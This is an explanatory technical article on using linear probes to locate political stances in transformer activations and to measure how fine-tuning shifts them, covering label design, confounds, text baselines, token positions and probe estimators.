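# Linear probes and projection shifts: locating a stance in a transformer's activations and measuring how fine-tuning moves it

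## What a stance probe and a projection shift measure

A linear probe is a simple statistical model, usually a logistic or linear regression, trained to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. When the network is a language model and the property is an opinion, such as whether a passage argues for or against rent control, the probe tests whether the opinion can be read from the activations along a single direction. After fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new text, researchers can run the same prompts through the old and new versions and measure how far the activations have moved along that direction. Probes need little data or computation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, puts the requirement at a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per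 input.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. Each layer then computes an update for every token position and adds it to what was already there. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer ℓ as

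h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 is the embedding, Attn_k is the output of the attention heads in layer k, and MLP_k is the output of a small feed-forward network in the same layer. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to that position's residual stream. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer cancels it.

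This affects where to put a probe. A model writes its answer one token at a time, computing each new token from the final activation at the last position. If a prompt contains a paragraph against rent control followed by the question "Do you agree?", what the model computes at the paragraph's words can affect the answer only if attention heads at later positions copy it forward. A probe on the paragraph's last word might separate supporters from opponents perfectly even if no head copies that information forward. After the last layer, the activation at that word cannot affect the answer, because no attention layer remains to copy it.

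Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect any one of the 4,096 entries to mean anything in particular. If an opinion has a simple location in this space, it is more likely to be a direction that mixes many entries.

### Stance, probe, projection

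A stance is a position for or against something, or a place on an axis of opinion such as liberal to conservative, and it always has a holder. One prompt can involve four holders. For example, a user might mention that she is a socialist, paste in a newspaper editorial, and ask for a reply in the voice of a conservative senator. The user, the editorial's author, and the simulated senator each have a stance. The model may have one too, meaning the answer it tends to give when it plays no role. A probe that predicts the author's stance is not by itself evidence of the model's stance.

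To fit a probe, a researcher collects activations h at one layer and position, together with a stance label for each, and finds the weights w and offset b that make

score = w·h + b

predict the labels best. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds up the results. In logistic regression a positive score means "for" and a negative one "against". In a regression on an ideology scale the score is the predicted place on the scale. Fitting changes only w and b, and the language model stays as it was.

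Dividing w by its length gives the probe direction u. The projection of an activation h onto u is the single number u·h. The probe's score is this projection multiplied by the length of w, plus a fixed offset.

Suppose two hundred texts are points on a sheet of paper, with two dimensions standing in for 4,096. Texts that favour rent control form one cloud, texts that oppose it form another, and the clouds overlap a little. If we draw a line through the two centres and drop every point straight onto it, the place where a point lands is its projection. The simplest probe uses the direction of this line, which is the mean of one class minus the mean of the other. Logistic regression usually gives a somewhat tilted line, because its result also depends on the shape of the clouds. With either method, a point can move at right angles to the line without changing its projection, and in Llama-3.1-8B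 it can do so in 4,095 dimensions. Tsatsos likewise notes that his own probes measure only the component of an activation along w.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, say several thousand answers with a steady political slant, and changes the model's weights. Ordinarily it leaves the architecture alone, so the same prompt gives a list of the same length at the same layer and position, and one can subtract one list from the other. The projection shift is

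Δ = u·h_after − u·h_before,

with u held fixed at the direction found before fine-tuning. Some made-up numbers show why an average shift is not enough. Say that texts against rent control have a mean projection of −1 before fine-tuning and texts for it a mean of +1. If the means afterwards are 0.5 and 2.5, both groups have moved by 1.5. This is a common shift, and the separation, the distance between the two means, is still 2. If the means afterwards are −2 and +2, the average shift over both groups is zero, yet the separation has doubled. These are very different things to have done to a model.

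### How well the classes separate

Whether a separation of 2 between the class means is large depends on how widely each class spreads along the line. The statistic d′ (d-prime) accounts for this by dividing the distance between the means by the standard deviation that the classes share. Papers more often report the AUC, the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

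The two are tied together if each class follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between a random "for" projection and a random "against" projection is then normal too, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. With d′ = 2, the argument is about 1.41 and the AUC about 0.92. That is not 92% accuracy. A cut-off halfway between the means would label only about 84% of the examples correctly.

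Two properties of the AUC cause problems later. First, it saturates. Doubling d′ from 2 to 4 raises it only from 0.92 to about 0.998, so fine-tuning could move two stances much further apart while barely changing the AUC. Second, it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 1.5 to every projection leaves it unchanged, so it cannot detect a common shift of any size.

### The assumption behind the line

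The usual reason for expecting an opinion to lie along a line is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They found that a large share of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify its tools instead of testing it.

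The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which covers every feature a network uses, is very probably false. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version, which covers only some features, is safe to assume but doesn't establish that any particular feature is linear. A direction for sentiment is no evidence of a direction for views on immigration. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only once it names the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the evaluation data. Their best example is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but when researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The network represented the board almost perfectly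 linearly, but not in terms of black and white. A probe for "liberal" may likewise fail because the label doesn't match how the network represents the stance, even if that representation is linear.

Even for one feature, the linear representation hypothesis includes more than one testable claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. The most useful division for probing is an older one by Park and colleagues, as set out by Lee and colleagues. It distinguishes three questions: whether the activation differences between inputs that differ only in the concept share a subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector to the activations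 changes the concept in the output. An ordinary probe tests only whether the concept can be measured. Park and colleagues proved that the three properties are linked under a suitable choice of geometry, but their proof applies only to a model's last layer, and the evidence on political perspective comes from intermediate layers.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear structure has to exist, because attention heads move information through linear maps and the final step from activation to next token is also linear. Any feature that passes through such a map, they say, must occupy the same linear subspace in every context. To test what happens without that constraint, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear output step with a non-linear one. The model got about 95% of validation problems right, while a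 linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. The probe did succeed in runs where the network happened to arrange its numbers in a circular pattern.

The experiment is a good reason not to conclude that a feature is missing just because a linear probe fails to find it. The theorem is of limited help because it applies only to features that a linear map can already decode. It doesn't establish whether a stance on gun control is one of them, so linearity still has to be checked case by case.

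### From thermometers to opinions

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) traces the method to studies of word embeddings in 2015. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the layer-by-layer version. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed. Later layers can't add information about the image that earlier layers lacked, but they make the same information easier for a linear classifier to use. Similarly, the words of a paragraph against rent control already contain its author's stance, and a successful probe shows that the stance is available in a form a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio also found that in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so a good score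 may have little to do with what the network has learned.

Belinkov's survey collected doubts about baselines, about probes that memorise their training data, and above all about causation. He concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend, but that relative ones, such as how extractable a property is, are easier to support. Researchers have since probed for more abstract properties. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear directions for truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal, pessimism, and liberal or conservative perspective. Kim and colleagues found the last of these in three models of about seven billion parameters in their study of US lawmakers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes probes on successive checkpoints of a model in training, which showed that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early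 in pre-training.

### Decodable, used, changed

Papers on stance probes can support three easily confused claims, each of which needs separate evidence: that the stance is linearly decodable, that the model uses the probe's direction, and that fine-tuning changed the stance.

A stance is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it better than stated baselines do, on examples the probe wasn't trained on. Whether a stance meets this definition depends heavily on the baselines. Tsatsos trained probes to recognise unsafe requests and compared them with a classifier that used only the prompt's text. On a test set in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's. On prompts from other sources the difference was smaller, as little as 0.03 for one model. A text-only classifier can also do well on political texts, because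 the two sides often use different words for the same thing.

A model uses a direction if changing the activations' component along it changes the output. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still decode it. The older experiments that Belinkov reviews give mixed evidence on whether models use what probes decode. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes could decode well and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. Probe accuracy alone can't show whether a model uses a direction, so researchers intervene by steering (adding a multiple of the direction while the model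 runs) or ablation (removing the component along it).

The claim about fine-tuning rests on the projection shift, and it goes furthest beyond what was measured. A model's activations can shift along a direction it doesn't use, which leaves its answers unchanged. Its answers can also change without a shift if fine-tuning acted on later layers or along another direction. The direction itself may rotate. Tsatsos compared base models with their successors and measured rotations of 17° to 35° in the direction from safe to unsafe prompts, although the old probes' AUC on the same test set changed by less than 0.03. Even a real shift may not be a change in the model's own stance. A model fine-tuned on partisan news might have become more partisan, or only better at recognising partisan authors.

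## Defining the stance and building the labelled examples

Suppose a training set contains the sentence "My uncle thinks the tax is theft." The uncle opposes the tax, but the writer may not, since people often attribute an opinion to a relative because they don't hold it themselves. A language model that has just read the sentence might generate an answer calling the tax reasonable if asked about it. The sentence needs a single label to train a probe, and the correct label depends on whose stance it records. The uncle's is "against", the writer's is "unclear", and the model's, if it gives that answer, is "for".

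Labels come from three sources. A researcher can have the model speak as a named person and take the label from an outside measure of that person, as the study of US lawmakers did with scores based on their votes. She can also label a text by what it supports, or ask the model a question and use its answer as the label. These sources can give different labels for the same prompt. If the model has to continue a speech by a senator who has always voted for the tax, and the speech quotes the uncle opposing it, the senator's record gives the label "for", the quoted sentence gives "against", and the model's answer in its own voice could be either.

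A probe trained on named politicians may learn only the shortcut of telling Democrats from Republicans. That would be enough to predict voting scores quite well, so it's worth checking whether the probe also ranks members of the same party correctly. The other two sources have their own shortcuts.

### Text in the assistant's voice

A label that seems to record a model's own stance can instead describe a text the model was given. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, looked for a "consciousness vector" in three small chat models from Meta and Google. They used 3,096 prompt-response pairs released by Chua and colleagues, 2,472 for training and 624 held out. Each response either affirms that the assistant is conscious or denies it, for example "As a language model, I am not sentient". Kim and colleagues ran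 the pairs through each model, recorded the activation at the last content word or word piece, and subtracted the mean for denials from the mean for affirmations. Because all three models processed the same corpus, the labels describe what a text in the assistant's voice claims, which may differ from what each model would have answered.

A probe trained on this corpus could learn to detect the stock phrase "as a language model", the word "not", or the difference between agreeing and disagreeing instead of the stance. The steering results are consistent with the last of these. Adding the vector while the models ran raised their ratings of their own mind from 2.17 to 7.04 on a scale of 0 to 10. Ratings for chatbots, technology and natural objects also rose, to between 6.8 and 7.0, and those for animals rose to 7.5. Ratings for humans began at 7.0 and barely changed. Kim and colleagues interpret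 this as a sign that attributing mind to oneself is linked to attributing it to other things. They may be right, but a vector that made the models answer such questions more affirmatively would produce similar ratings. Adding prompts like "Are you only a program, with no inner life?", where "yes" is the denial, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The model's own answer

Labels taken from a model's answers can be confounded with topic, because a model tends to answer the same question the same way every time. If it always supports a carbon tax and always opposes a flat tax, a probe that only recognises the topic will predict its answers perfectly.

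In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) got around this by giving models conflicting evidence. Each item has a factual question and two documents with incompatible answers. One document might date the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model often answers from one document without mentioning the disagreement, and the label is the document its answer came from. The items use factual claims rather than political opinions, but one could build similar items from two opposing editorials.

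In Qwen 0.8B, the difference between the class means gave an AUC of 0.99 on held-out items. The benchmark normally puts the original answer in the first document and the altered one in the second, so the direction might have tracked position or truth instead of the model's choice. Assefa and Cho reversed the order of the documents, and the projection still tracked which document the model answered from, with an AUC of 0.997. The result also held when the two answers were similar strings. To check whether the model was answering from memory, they asked the questions without any documents. In 1,131 of 1,386 usable cases, the model produced neither answer.

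Their controls don't remove the answer itself, because the AUC of 0.99 comes from activations averaged over the tokens where the model states its choice. Probes at the end of the prompt did much worse. In the steering tests, adding the direction raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%, and a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction can influence the choice, but weaker evidence that the model had settled on a side before it began to answer, as "commitment" suggests. The AUC also covers only clear cases, because Assefa and Cho dropped answers that they couldn't assign to one document, including 119 of 500 in the reversed order.

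They gave disclosure, meaning whether the answer mentions the conflict, a separate label. The best direction for it appeared at a later layer, before the response began, and reached an AUC of only 0.77. Anyone who labels political answers needs the same distinction. An answer such as "People disagree about this" is neither for nor against, and forcing it into either class will train the probe partly on evasiveness.

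### When one axis is too few

Many political labels use a single left-right scale, which doesn't fit every party. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of France's National Front, which people commonly call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. They use four axes instead: equality against market, globe against nation, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. For 970 news headlines on 17 topics, they had GPT-4o write statements from the left and the right side of an axis, about 10,000 in all.

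They then compared the directions for different axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, one of their methods gave a similarity of 0.85 between the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right). By layer 28 it was −0.17. Hu and colleagues describe this as the model disentangling two confounded concepts. I would be more careful with the early figure, because the left and right statements almost overlap at early layers and a direction fitted there may mostly reflect GPT-4o's phrasing.

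The practical evidence for several axes is better. A single left-right probe did nearly as well as the separate probes on held-out statements from the same dataset, but worse on outside statements from the political quiz 8values and a bias test on the news site AllSides. Those two sites had also supplied the concept definitions and the headlines, so this was a fairly easy test of generalisation.

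Even if a study needs only one axis, its texts should vary on the others. If every supporter of high taxes in the set also supports open borders, a researcher can't tell which of the two opinions the probe has found.

### Confounds and matched pairs

The standard remedy for most confounds is to use matched pairs of texts that are as alike as possible except for the stance. For example, one text might argue for rent control and the other against it, both about the same city, in the same format and in about forty words. The probe can't use anything the two texts share to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues applied this principle to a related direction, for attributing minds to things. They found that instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, had rotated this direction further away from the direction for refusing harmful requests. For their control, they kept the subjects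 of their questions but replaced the mental attributes with physical ones, such as durability. The control direction showed no significant change, so the subjects alone didn't explain the effect.

Matching fails for anything that always changes together with the stance. Sentiment is the usual culprit. If supporters of rent control always sound pleased and opponents always sound angry, the pairs match in topic and length, and the probe learns anger. The remedy is to write both tones for both sides:

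| | Approving tone | Hostile tone |
|---|---|---|
| For rent control | "Rent control has given this street a future." | "Landlords bled this street dry until rent control stopped them." |
| Against rent control | "Builders will fill this street with homes once rent control goes." | "Rent control has emptied this street." |

Negation should be balanced in the same way. "I don't oppose rent control" should appear among the supporting texts and "I don't support it" among the opposing ones, and both sides should also include statements without negation. Each side should sometimes use the other's vocabulary, so that words like "tenants" or "free market" don't reveal the stance. Length is easy to match within a pair. For natural texts, one can sort by length into bands and keep equal numbers from each side in every band.

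Refusals are harder to handle, because a chat model may decline to argue one side more often than the other. They should have their own label, outside both classes, and a researcher should compare how often disclaimers remain in each class. Measuring the overlap between the stance direction and a refusal direction also helps. In the Llama model, the consciousness vector had a cosine of −0.15 with the refusal direction at the layer used for steering. This is small, so the vector isn't simply the refusal direction with its sign reversed.

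When the label is the model's own answer and "Yes" always means support, a probe trained on activations near the answer can learn to detect the word "Yes" instead of the stance. Counterbalancing the prompts breaks the link between "Yes" and support. Half the prompts ask whether the city should keep the tax and half ask whether it should scrap it, so "Yes" means support in one half and opposition in the other. In multiple-choice prompts, support is option A half the time and option B the other half. A later stage tests whether a direction found with one format works with another.

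Another remedy is to read the activation before the model has seen or written any answer. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires this for a different task, detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. An activation computed over the answer partly reflects how well the model does on the question, and inflated performance is what the paper tries to explain. Similarly, a probe that detects the word "oppose" in the model's reply can't help explain why the model opposed something.

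### Holding out whole topics

If researchers split their texts at random, arguments about gun control end up in both the training and the test set. A probe can then score better on the test by learning that "background checks" goes with one side. Putting all the texts on a topic in the test set prevents this.

In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) tested how well linear probes trained on frozen models work on new topics. Their stance data contained 25,492 arguments on eight topics, including nuclear energy and gun control, each labelled pro, con or neutral. They scored the probes by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. On new topics, the stance score fell by an average of 11.0 points across eight models, compared with 0.5 points for part-of-speech tagging.

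The larger models' scores dropped even more on new topics. Llama-2 13B scored 66.8 on familiar topics and 44.2 on new ones. ALBERT, with about a thousandth of the parameters, scored 54.8 and 45.9, so Llama-2 did better only on topics the probe had already seen. GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, scored 34.1 on new topics, close to the score of about 33 expected from guessing among three balanced classes.

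These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. The labels also make the task harder, because "pro" means in favour of nuclear energy in one topic and in favour of gun control in another. Those positions have little political content in common, so a model could transfer little more than a general sense of supporting whatever is under discussion. The low scores don't show that the models lacked a direction for each issue.

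Not every abstract property fails in this way. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes for grammatical errors mostly carried over to kinds of error they hadn't been trained on, although accuracy was 7% to 14% higher within the same kind. It is therefore reasonable to require a stance probe to transfer across topics. A probe that works on only one issue can still be useful, as long as it is described as a probe for that issue rather than for conservatism.

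The source of the texts can also be a confound. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a confound between corpus and essay topic in probes for language learners' proficiency. For political texts, the equivalent is taking the left-wing examples from one magazine and the right-wing ones from another.

### Text-only baselines

A text-only classifier shows how much of a probe's success is possible without a language model. Any stance probe should be compared with one before its results are believed. Most of the evidence that such baselines matter comes from safety research.

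Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% in most cases. Probes on the first layer already reached 94% to 98%.

The probes then failed on other datasets. One trained on Llama-3.1-70B detected only 0.4% of the malicious prompts in a collection outside its training data. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests correctly. Paraphrasing the requests to remove the typical phrasing raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. The models themselves classified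 at least 96% of the original prompts correctly when asked directly, so the failure lay in what the probes had learned.

Wang and colleagues paired one harmless dataset with one malicious one, so the probe could learn any difference between the two collections. They conclude that relying on superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but I think their experiments support a narrower claim. Tsatsos's probes still clearly beat a text classifier when alarming words were matched across the classes.

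Testing on held-out sources doesn't always reveal that a probe relies on template wording. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes a probe for whether a moral question is about rules or consequences. When each source was held out in turn, the probe was at least 90% accurate on three of the four. On questions rewritten to remove the templates' wording, its accuracy was 59.4%. That was 15.6 percentage points above the better of two statistical text baselines, but a simple keyword list got 75.0%. The baselines should include a hand-made keyword list, which takes an afternoon to write.

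Braun proposes a fuller set, which he calls nuisance features. It contains averaged token embeddings, counts of short character sequences, surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an independent language model assigns to the text. He defines excess separability as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a classifier trained on all these features together. He also runs the procedure with random labels, with random directions, on sets matched for length, and on two random halves of a single set. An apparent effect with the random labels or the random halves means something is wrong with the procedure.

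The subtraction can mislead, as Braun found by simulation. With a fixed amount of data, a baseline classifier with more features estimates its weights less well, so its accuracy falls and the probe's apparent advantage grows. When he enlarged the control set from 96 to 1,200 features, the rate of false alarms rose from 3% to 99%. For a stance probe, it is therefore sensible to tune several text classifiers as carefully as the probe, on the same splits, and to report every score alongside the differences.

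### A worked design

One example of a stance is whether a passage's author wants the government to do more or less in the economy. Because the stance belongs to the author, the model doesn't need to answer anything, which avoids the answer-token problem.

The examples cover 24 policy proposals. Twelve would expand the government's role, such as rent control or a higher minimum wage, and twelve would shrink it, such as privatising the railways or abolishing tariffs. Supporting the proposal means wanting more government in half of the topics and less in the other half, so a probe that detects only approval of a proposal will get an AUC of about 0.5 over the whole set.

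Each topic needs 40 matched pairs, ten for each combination of tone (approving or hostile) and negation (present or absent). The two passages in a pair have the same tone and differ in length by no more than 5%. If language models draft them, at least two models should each write passages for both sides, so that no model's style indicates a stance. Two readers who don't know the intended label then judge what the author of each passage wants, and any pair they disagree on is discarded. Drafting 50 pairs per topic allows for these losses.

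| Part | Topics | Pairs | Passages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 12 | 480 | 960 | Fit the probe and the text baselines |
| Selection | 4 | 160 | 320 | Choose the layer and other settings |
| Test | 4 | 160 | 320 | Compare the probe with the baselines |
| Locked | 4 | 160 | 320 | Final check, then measure the projection shift |

Every part contains equal numbers of expanding and shrinking proposals. The researcher rotates the 20 topics in the first three parts five times, so that each is a test topic once. After fixing the settings, the researcher trains a final probe on all 20 topics and tests it on the locked topics.

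The locked topics also get two extra sets. One has 80 passages by human writers, ten for each side of each topic, to check that the probe doesn't depend on machine-written prose. The other has 80 pairs in which the author reports an opponent's view and then rejects it. If the probe classifies these texts by the opponent's view, it is detecting opinions mentioned in the text, regardless of who holds them.

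The number of topics limits the precision more than the number of passages does. Suppose the probe's average AUC on the 20 rotating topics is 0.83, the best text baseline's is 0.80, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.08 across topics. The standard error of the average gap is then about 0.08/√20, or 0.018, and probably somewhat more, because the rotations share training data. The gap of 0.03 is less than two standard errors. Adding topics would do more to settle whether it is real than writing another thousand passages on the same 20, which would help little.

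## Recording activations and fitting the probe

A researcher runs each of the 960 training passages through the model and fits the probe on one activation vector per passage. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and a forty-word passage has about fifty token positions, so there are about 1,600 vectors to choose from. Saving one position at every layer takes about a quarter of a megabyte per passage, so it makes sense to save several candidates and use the selection topics to choose between them.

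### Where in the layer

Researchers usually record the residual stream after a layer, because it contains everything that layer passes on to the next. They can also record what the attention heads or the feed-forward network add to the stream. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of how a language model trades off pain and pleasure, compares these sites. Linear probes explained up to 81% of the variance in pain intensity from attention outputs, 74% from feed-forward outputs, and 71% from the residual stream. Each figure is the best over all layers and the last five token positions, so luck may account for some of the difference.

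A researcher can also probe a single attention head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, and each head outputs 128 numbers before the layer combines the heads. A probe with 128 weights is less likely to overfit than one with 4,096, and finding a head that carries the stance gives a clue about how the information moves through the model. However, with 1,024 heads to choose from, the best one can score well by luck. On the 320 selection passages, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of 1,024 useless heads would reach about 0.60. The chosen head therefore needs to be tested on new topics. The residual stream is the safer choice for measuring a projection shift, because a direction in one head's output misses whatever fine-tuning changes in the other heads.

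The last layer needs special care. HuggingFace's transformers library, which many researchers use to run open models, returns the activations as a list with the embedding first and then one entry per layer. Tsatsos checked the library's source code and found that for Llama and Qwen2 models, every layer's entry is the raw residual stream except the last, which has already passed through the model's final RMS normalisation. This step divides an activation by the root mean square of its components and multiplies each component by a learned weight, so two activations that differ only in length come out identical. Projections at the last layer therefore aren't on the same scale as those at earlier layers, and a projection shift there would include any change that fine-tuning made to the learned weights. A hook, which is a small function that copies the layer's output before the normalisation,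 avoids this.

Off-by-one errors are also easy to make. Tsatsos numbers layers from zero, so his layer 17 is entry 18 in the list, while other authors count from one.

### Which token

Researchers usually record activations at the last token because attention can bring it information from everything before it. But in a chat model, the last token of the prompt usually belongs to the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks whose turn it is. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that probes separated short-term from long-term choices with about 93% accuracy at the template's closing line break, which is the same in every prompt. At the last token of the choice itself, accuracy rose to 99.2%, and the vector between the class means was more than eleven times as long.

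Accuracy is higher at the second position, the template token, but the better position depends on what the probe is for. A probe on the last word of a choice is next to the words that express it, and may detect little more than those words. A probe on the template token can use only what attention has copied forward, and the model starts its answer from there. The last token of the passage is therefore better for probing the author's stance, and the template token for probing the model's coming answer.

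When passages are processed in a batch, software pads the shorter ones to match the longest. If the padding comes at the end, the "last token" of a short passage is filler. Tsatsos avoided this by padding on the left, and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens.

An average over n tokens gives the score

score = (1/n) Σ (w·h_j + b), summed over tokens j = 1 to n.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this form, without the offset, as a baseline. For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. But fitting the probe to single tokens gives a different result from fitting it to averages, because the training examples differ.

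Other methods of pooling, or combining a text's tokens into one vector, are less suitable for measuring a shift. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Fine-tuning could then change the score by changing those weights, even if no token moved along the stance direction. Max pooling takes the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens, so it can produce a vector that the model never computed at any position. It can still work well for classification. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), it did best on texts about social issues and corporate governance, while the last token did best on environmental texts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the last token better than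 max pooling for truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they tested.

A probe trained at one token position may not work at others. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions, which come first in the prompt, and a user's. In two models, they trained probes at the last token of the developer's instructions and tested them at later positions. Accuracy there was 47% to 53%, close to chance, although probes did well when tested at the position where they were trained.

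A probe can fail at the usual position in one model and succeed there in others. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues, with one prompt in each pair framed as coming from a real user and the other from an evaluator, and averaged the differences between the paired prompts' last-token activations. They tested the direction on 100 real chat requests and 100 questions from an honesty benchmark. It reached an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, but in Nemotron3-49B it did so only in the first few layers and stayed near chance in the rest.

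For this model, Heidari and colleagues also averaged the score over all tokens of the prompt. From the middle layers on, the AUC was then about 0.3, so the scores separated the two groups in the wrong direction. A threshold set on two other benchmarks had the opposite orientation. They conclude that the separation is real and that its sign depends on the benchmark. It's doubtful whether such a score still measures awareness of being tested, because chat requests and benchmark questions differ in topic, style and length, and an average over every token can reflect all these differences. A stance probe whose sign flipped between topics would be useless for measuring a shift.

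For the worked design, the last token of the passage is a reasonable first choice for recording activations. An average over the passage's tokens, excluding the template and any instructions, can serve as a check.

### Four ways to fit the line

The simplest estimator is the difference of class means:

w = δ = μ_for − μ_against.

Here μ_for and μ_against are the average activations of the supporting and opposing passages. The formula needs no tuning and describes how the two averages differ. It does not account for how much activations vary within each class.

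The second estimator corrects for the spread:

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. It measures how much each coordinate varies, and how much each pair of coordinates varies together, among passages with the same stance. Multiplying the mean difference δ by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight on directions where those passages differ a lot. The result is Fisher's linear discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUC. With fewer passages than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so researchers add a constant λ to its diagonal and use (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ. As λ grows, this direction turns towards the mean difference.

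Logistic regression models the probability of the label directly:

P(for) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Logistic regression finds the weights w and bias b that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. It suits two-class labels and doesn't require the activations in each class to be normally distributed. If they are normal with equal covariance, and data are unlimited, w points in the same direction as Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the shared covariance and δ is the difference between the class means.

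Ridge regression is for graded stances, such as a lawmaker's score on a scale from liberal to conservative. It minimises

Σ (w·h_i + b − y_i)² + λ|w|²,

where y_i is the score of example i, the sum runs over all examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, break the solution down by principal components, perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The weight along each one is

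weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n),

with n the number of examples. If the labels are just 0 and 1, ridge regression gives the same direction as the second estimator with λ/n on the diagonal.

### Two directions from the same data

A two-dimensional example shows how far the estimators can differ. Suppose the classes are normal, the difference between their means is δ = (2, 1), and the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The gap between the means is twice as large in the first coordinate as in the second, but the standard deviation among passages in the same class is four times as large, at 2 instead of 0.5.

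The class means lie √5 ≈ 2.24 apart along the mean difference. The variance along that direction is (4·4 + 1·0.25)/5 = 3.25, so the standard deviation is 1.80 and d′ is 2.24/1.80 = 1.24. The corrected weights are Σ⁻¹δ = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). With these weights, the mean scores differ by 0.5·2 + 4·1 = 5 and the score variance is 0.25·4 + 16·0.25 = 5, so d′ is 5/√5 = 2.24. The cosine between the two directions is 5/(√5·√16.25) ≈ 0.55, an angle of about 56°.

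| Estimator | Weights | d′ | AUC | Angle from mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 1) | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0° |
| Corrected, λ = 2.125 | (0.33, 0.42) | 1.57 | 0.87 | 26° |
| Corrected, λ = 0 | (0.5, 4) | 2.24 | 0.94 | 56° |

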